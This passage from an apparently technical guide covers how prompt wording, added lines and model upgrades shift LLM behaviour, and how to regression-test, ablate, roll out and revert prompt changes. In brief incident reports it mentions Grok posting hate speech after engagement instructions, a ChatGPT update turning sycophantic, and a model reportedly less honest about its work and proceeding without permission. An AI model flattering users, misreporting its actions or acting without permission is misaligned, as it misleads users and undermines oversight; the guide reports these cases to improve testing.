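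Telling the agent to think very deeply multiplied its reasoning by 1.6 to 2.2, and demanding absolute certainty multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.9. The version closest to a paraphrase, which repeated the existing requirements in a long extra paragraph, barely changed the cost. The extra reasoning therefore came from what the other sentences requested, not from the prompt's length.

Weinberger and Hozez separated these effects from chance reasonably well. They compared each run with the median of the original prompt's runs on the same task, with the same model and agent software, and resampled the tasks to obtain intervals. However, most of their prompt versions give different instructions rather than paraphrasing the original, and they limit their main findings to the exact sentences they tested. The tasks were also so easy that wording could have little effect on success.

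A small follow-up suggests that wording matters more when a task is less clearly specified. An instruction to work efficiently and stop as soon as the acceptance criteria were met had done no harm on the well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, three of five runs with this instruction failed the hidden tests because the agent hadn't opened the file containing the relevant requirements. None of the five runs without the instruction failed. Ten runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the explanation is plausible.

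The effect of an instruction also depends on the software around the model. Giving only the goal, without the scope or test command, reduced reasoning in Claude Code, while in another agent program, PI.DEV, it made the result harder to verify. A developer who moves a prompt to different agent software should repeat the comparison there and record the cost and number of steps as well as the pass rate.

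### Why rewording changes an answer

Any rewording is likely to change the scores of the possible next tokens a little. Whether the answer changes depends largely on how close the leading scores were. Suppose that a reply to a refund question turns on the choice between "can" and "cannot", and that rewording the message lowers the score of "can" by 0.5 relative to "cannot". At a temperature of 1, ignoring all other tokens, this would have the following effects:

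| Lead of "can" before rewording | Probability of "can" before | After | Choice with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 92% | "can" both times |
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | changes to "cannot" |

This explains why models are most sensitive to wording when they are least confident, as Zhuo and colleagues found. It also fits the results for Gemma-2, whose answers were much steadier on school science than on graduate-level science. With greedy decoding, the second customer's answer switches even though the probability of "can" moves by only 12 percentage points. Tests at temperature zero can therefore make a small effect of wording look large in individual cases.

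Yu and colleagues looked for signs of such shifts inside Qwen2.5-3B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert its internal state after each layer into approximate token probabilities. In two of their examples, the right answer became more probable in the later layers when the model was given the original question, while a rewrite shifted probability towards a wrong answer. We can't tell from a few examples how common this is. The researchers also found that harmful and harmless rewrites had similar lengths and grammatical complexity, so a developer can't identify risky wording just by looking for long or complicated sentences.

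Training can make a model less sensitive to wording. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rewritten questions, it answered 17% of questions from one dataset correctly under all their rewrites, up from 6%. It answered 35% correctly under at least one rewrite, down from 38%. The model had apparently become more consistent in using facts it already knew, rather than learning many new ones.

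A prompt's wording can also affect a model's answer by changing the text the model writes before it. When Li and colleagues took a priority rule that a Qwen model had written in its reasoning and replaced it with a neutral sentence, the model chose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. Paraphrasing the rule did not have the same effect. Rewording a prompt may therefore change a decision by leading the model to bring up a different consideration.

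This may be why open-ended writing and agent work seem more sensitive to wording than short answers. A short factual answer can begin in many ways and still give the same fact. A story has no correct ending, so two stories that begin differently can stay different, and an agent's early choices determine which files it reads later.

The refund assistant should give the same answer about an unworn jumper returned on day 10 under any sensible wording. Its answer to the customer whose jumper "went bobbly after two washes" is more likely to change with the wording, because the prompt doesn't define "faulty" and the model may give approval and refusal nearly equal probability. If the author can test only a few rewordings, borderline messages like this one are the best ones to test them on.

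## Testing changes to a prompt already in use

Few deployed prompts stay the same. The shop adds a rule about gifts, a colleague shortens a paragraph, or the provider retires the model the author tested the prompt on. Any of these can affect p(x) even for messages unrelated to the change, so the old pass rate may no longer apply.

### How a line affects behaviour it doesn't mention

A model computes each token from all the text before it, so every line of a prompt can affect every part of the reply. Suppose the shop adds "Keep replies under 40 words". The line contains nothing about faults, but asking whether a lamp returned late is faulty takes a dozen words, and the assistant may leave the question out to stay within the limit. It would then refuse more customers with faulty lamps. An author who tests the new line only on ordinary returns will see shorter replies and miss this problem.

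Extra text can also shorten the reasoning a model does before it replies. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models programming problems together with irrelevant or additional material. In a multi-turn conversation, Qwen3.5-27B wrote less than a third as many reasoning tokens as for the problem alone. A single line is a much smaller addition, so its effect is probably smaller.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, measured side effects of prompt changes on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. Appending generic rules to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5's acceptable outputs from 4 to 22 on a task that turns text into structured data. The same rules cut its acceptable outputs from 26 to 9 on a task that required answering questions from supplied documents, with citations. Commey also tried guidance written to avoid conflict with the task's own requirements, and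 Qwen's acceptable cited answers still fell from 26 to 21. The drop to 9 is far too large to be chance, but the drop to 21 could be, since a five-to-none split between losses and gains would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally likely.

### The Claude Code length limit

A harmful line can pass weeks of testing, as Anthropic's account of the Claude Code incident shows. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so in the weeks before its release Anthropic looked for ways to make it terser. One new line in Claude Code's system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls (requests to run a command or open a file) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with the model on 16 April 2026.

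While investigating user complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, one of the lines caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

The complaints had begun by early March, so this line can't explain the early ones. Anthropic also traced the wider problem to two other changes. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude seem forgetful. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Neither change involved the wording of a prompt, and both had ended before the length limit went live.

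The first tests probably missed the drop because they didn't include the kind of task on which the limit did harm. If so, repeating them for another month wouldn't have helped. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, also concludes that the evaluation set was too narrow.

But Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation had, how often it ran them or how much identical runs differed, so its account contains almost no evidence about randomness. With the variances assumed earlier for the refund prompt, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,220 cases with one run each, so the first tests could also have missed the drop because they had too few runs, even if they contained the right tasks. Anyone who runs many evaluations will see a few 3% drops by chance, though a drop like this in both models is less likely to be chance.

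Anthropic also says the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't describe those changes. The limit might have been harmless in a different prompt, and on some tasks brevity helps. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) studied problems on which large models do worse than small ones because they write too much. Asking for brief answers improved the large models' accuracy to 66.5%, while restricting them to the letter of the answer gave 61.7%.

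### The lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Grok's developer, xAI, which said that an update to other code on the night of 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use. The instructions were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

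xAI says it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being a test in which one removes a part and measures the change. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post. A third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

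xAI's statement gives no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed or whether one would have been enough. The explanation is plausible, though. Matching the tone of a post about gardening is harmless, and a test set of ordinary posts would probably have passed. The instructions also came back through a code update, so a review of deliberate edits to the prompt might have missed them. A developer should therefore save and compare the complete text that the software sends to the model, as well as the file that the prompt's author edits.

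### Why a new model can break an unchanged prompt

A new model computes different probabilities from the same text. Yang and colleagues found that a new model may no longer meet requirements the prompt never stated. Stated instructions can also cause problems, because developers often wrote them to correct an older model's behavior.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that the model is more concise than GPT-5.5, so an old "Be concise" instruction can make its replies too short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example of "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which was written for models that used a tool too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same instruction may make them use the tool too often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that telling the model to explain its internal reasoning in its reply can trigger a refusal. According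 to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question instead of making an assumption. That might improve the refund assistant, but it would break a prompt whose output goes straight into another program.

A behaviour lost in one model version can also return in a later one. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the small tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again. The effect of an upgrade also depends partly on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared model versions using two prompts for judging whether a document answers a search query. New versions misjudged some query-document pairs that their predecessors had judged correctly, and in nearly all model families this happened far more often with one prompt than with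 the other.

A newer model may also need much less text. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is the same kind of evidence Anthropic had for the length limit in April, and its strength depends on how much the evaluations cover.

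### Recording, rerunning and comparing

Before changing anything, the prompt's author should save the current prompt, the model version, the settings and the code that adds customer data together as one numbered version. The evaluation set and the judge's prompt need version numbers too. Otherwise, if the pass rate later drops, the author may not be able to tell which of these changes caused it.

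If both the prompt and the model have to change, it helps to change them one at a time. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends replacing the model's name first and making the narrowest safe set of changes. The prompt's author can run the old prompt on the old model, the old prompt on the new model, and then the edited prompt on the new model. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of the upgrade, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the edit.

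*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The old version should be rerun alongside the new one, in case the provider has changed something. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change to its systems, though a single repeat isn't enough to distinguish that from random variation.

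The author then compares the versions case by case. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one got it wrong. The negative flip rate is

negative flip rate = cases that changed from pass to fail / cases that passed before

Some cases flip from pass to fail at random. With the variances assumed earlier and a pass rate of 80%, rerunning even an unchanged prompt on 140 cases would flip about eight of them, or 7.5% of the 112 that passed the first time. The author should rerun the flipped cases and read the ones that keep failing only under the new version.

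### Setting the largest acceptable loss

It is easy to excuse a small drop after seeing it, so the author should decide beforehand how large a loss the shop would accept. Let d be the new pass rate minus the old one, SE its standard error and m the largest acceptable loss. The author releases the new version only if

d − 1.645 × SE > −m

With the factor 1.645, a version whose true loss is m or more has at most a 5% chance of being released. With 140 cases, five runs of each, and the variances from the earlier comparison, SE is 1.8 points. If m is 5 points, the new prompt passes if it scores no more than 2.1 points below the old one, and an equally good prompt will pass 88% of the time. If m is 3 points, the new prompt has to score about as high as the old one, and an equally good prompt will fail nearly half the time. Using a smaller m without rejecting so many equally good prompts requires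 a larger test.

A common rule is to release the new version unless it scores significantly worse, but the smaller the test, the more likely a worse prompt is to pass. With 24 cases run once each, a prompt that is truly 5 points worse would show a significant drop only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the author would see "no regressions" and release it.

Serious scenarios keep their own limits, like the earlier one for injury reports. *Alteron* (2026), a tool that tests new versions of text classifiers, set a threshold for each kind of behaviour. It flagged 16 of 81 comparisons between versions as regressions and 11 as serious enough to block a release. A version could be more accurate overall and still fail more often on inputs where the decision should have stayed the same. In September 2026, OpenAI applied a similar rule to a whole model and cancelled its release. Pearl (2026) reports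 in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become more willing to work, but was less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission.

Every extra limit adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of the shop's eight scenarios has a 5% chance of failing its check by luck, at least one will fail by luck about a third of the time. Retesting a scenario that fails on new cases is better than ignoring the alarm or abandoning the edit.

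### Removing lines to see what they do

To find out what a line contributes, the author can delete it and rerun the same cases. OpenAI recommends shortening prompts this way, removing one group of instructions at a time. In a sample of its own tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut cost by at least a third.

Removing a line measures its effect in the presence of all the others, and that effect may be different in another prompt. Suppose the shop has the 40-word limit and also a line telling the assistant to explain how to send an item back. These invented pass rates are for late returns:

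| | No return instructions | Return instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | 90% | 92% |
| Word limit | 90% | 80% |

Neither line does harm alone, but together they leave no room for the question about faults. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures such an interaction as the actual result minus the result predicted by adding up the separate effects, which here is 80 − (90 + 0 + 2) = −12 points. Removing only the limit from the full prompt gains 12 points, and removing only the return instructions gains 10. Both lines therefore seem harmful, but the author only needs to change one.

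Removal tests can miss the effect of duplicated instructions. If two lines each make the assistant ask about faults, removing either one changes nothing. An author who tests them separately may conclude that both are useless, delete both and lose the behaviour. Removing all the lines on one subject together avoids this mistake.

Testing every combination of lines would reveal all the interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added line, so twenty lines would give more than a million. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's prompt. It found that adding the component that looked best at each step was unreliable, and that the interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

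A few suspicious lines can be tested without running every combination of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components with eight of the 16 combinations. For four lines A, B, C and D, the prompt's author can test the prompts that contain an even number of them: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each line is then present in four prompts and absent from four, and the difference between the two averages estimates its effect without distortion from interactions between pairs. However, the design can't distinguish some of those interactions without further runs, for example an effect of A and B together from an effect of C and D together.

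Removing each of 20 lines in turn and running 140 cases five times per removal would take 14,000 runs, or £140 at a penny each. Even if no line mattered, on average one of the 20 removals would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Removal tests therefore make most sense after a failure, as in the Claude Code and Grok investigations, or when a prompt has grown long.

### Gradual release, monitoring and reversal

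Some failures will get past any evaluation set, but a gradual release limits how many people they reach. For example, the software might give the new prompt to a random 5% of customers, keep each customer on the same version, and compare the two groups. After the length-limit incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce the quality of the work, it would add gradual releases and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. It would also have more of its staff use the exact public version.

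The comparison needs something to count, such as how often customers ask for a person after the assistant's reply. If 10% normally do, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 1,800 conversations with the new prompt. A company with 20,000 conversations a day would collect them in two days by using the new prompt in 5% of conversations. A shop with 100 a day would need a year at the same share, so it has to rely on tests before release and on staff who read some of the replies.

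Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how engineers investigating its coding agent checked whether user retention was linked to details such as the model, software version and hardware. This analysis and separate evaluations on each type of hardware suggested that the agent performed slightly worse on some older machines, which OpenAI removed.

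But live data rarely include the right answer. A customer who is politely but wrongly refused may leave, and one who gets an undeserved refund won't complain. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model too flattering. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's admission that its A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, "didn't have the right signals" to detect the problem. Complaints are also hard to interpret, and Anthropic found the first reports of problems with Claude Code hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

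Someone who knows the refund policy should grade a random sample of live replies each week. The sample estimates the pass rate on real traffic, which an evaluation set written in advance may not represent. Replies to injury reports still need to be tested in advance, because these reports are too rare to appear in most weekly samples and the first live failure could hurt someone.

The shop also has to be able to go back to the previous version, so it must keep all of that version, including access to the old model, and decide beforehand what will trigger a reversal, such as any reply that tells a customer to keep using a dangerous heater. But *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that after a successful upgrade, going back to the older model can lose more correct judgements than the upgrade did. Reverting also can't recover money that an agent has already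 refunded.

### When a full test costs more than it saves

A full comparison of two refund prompts costs £14 in runs, plus perhaps two hours of somebody's time at £20 an hour, or £54 in all. Suppose that one edit in 20 lowers the pass rate by 3 points, that nobody would notice for 30 days, and that each failure costs £20. With 50 questions a day, skipping the test costs an average of

0.05 × 0.03 × 1,500 questions × £20 = £45 per edit

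A full test would lose money here even if it caught every bad edit. With 20,000 questions a day, the same calculation gives £18,000, so the test is cheap by comparison.

The average doesn't show rare disasters, so even the small shop should run its 30 injury reports after every edit, which costs £1.50 for five runs of each. It can save the full test for a batch of small edits. If a batch of eight fails because of one edit, the shop can find that edit in three more tests by repeatedly halving the group that might contain it. This works only if the edit causes the failure on its own, not in combination with others.

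*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no single measurement that predicted, across the question-answering, mathematics and coding tasks it studied, which questions a new version of a model would get wrong after the old version had answered them correctly. A developer who changes models therefore has no reliable way to pick out the few test cases worth rerunning, and it is safer to rerun them all.
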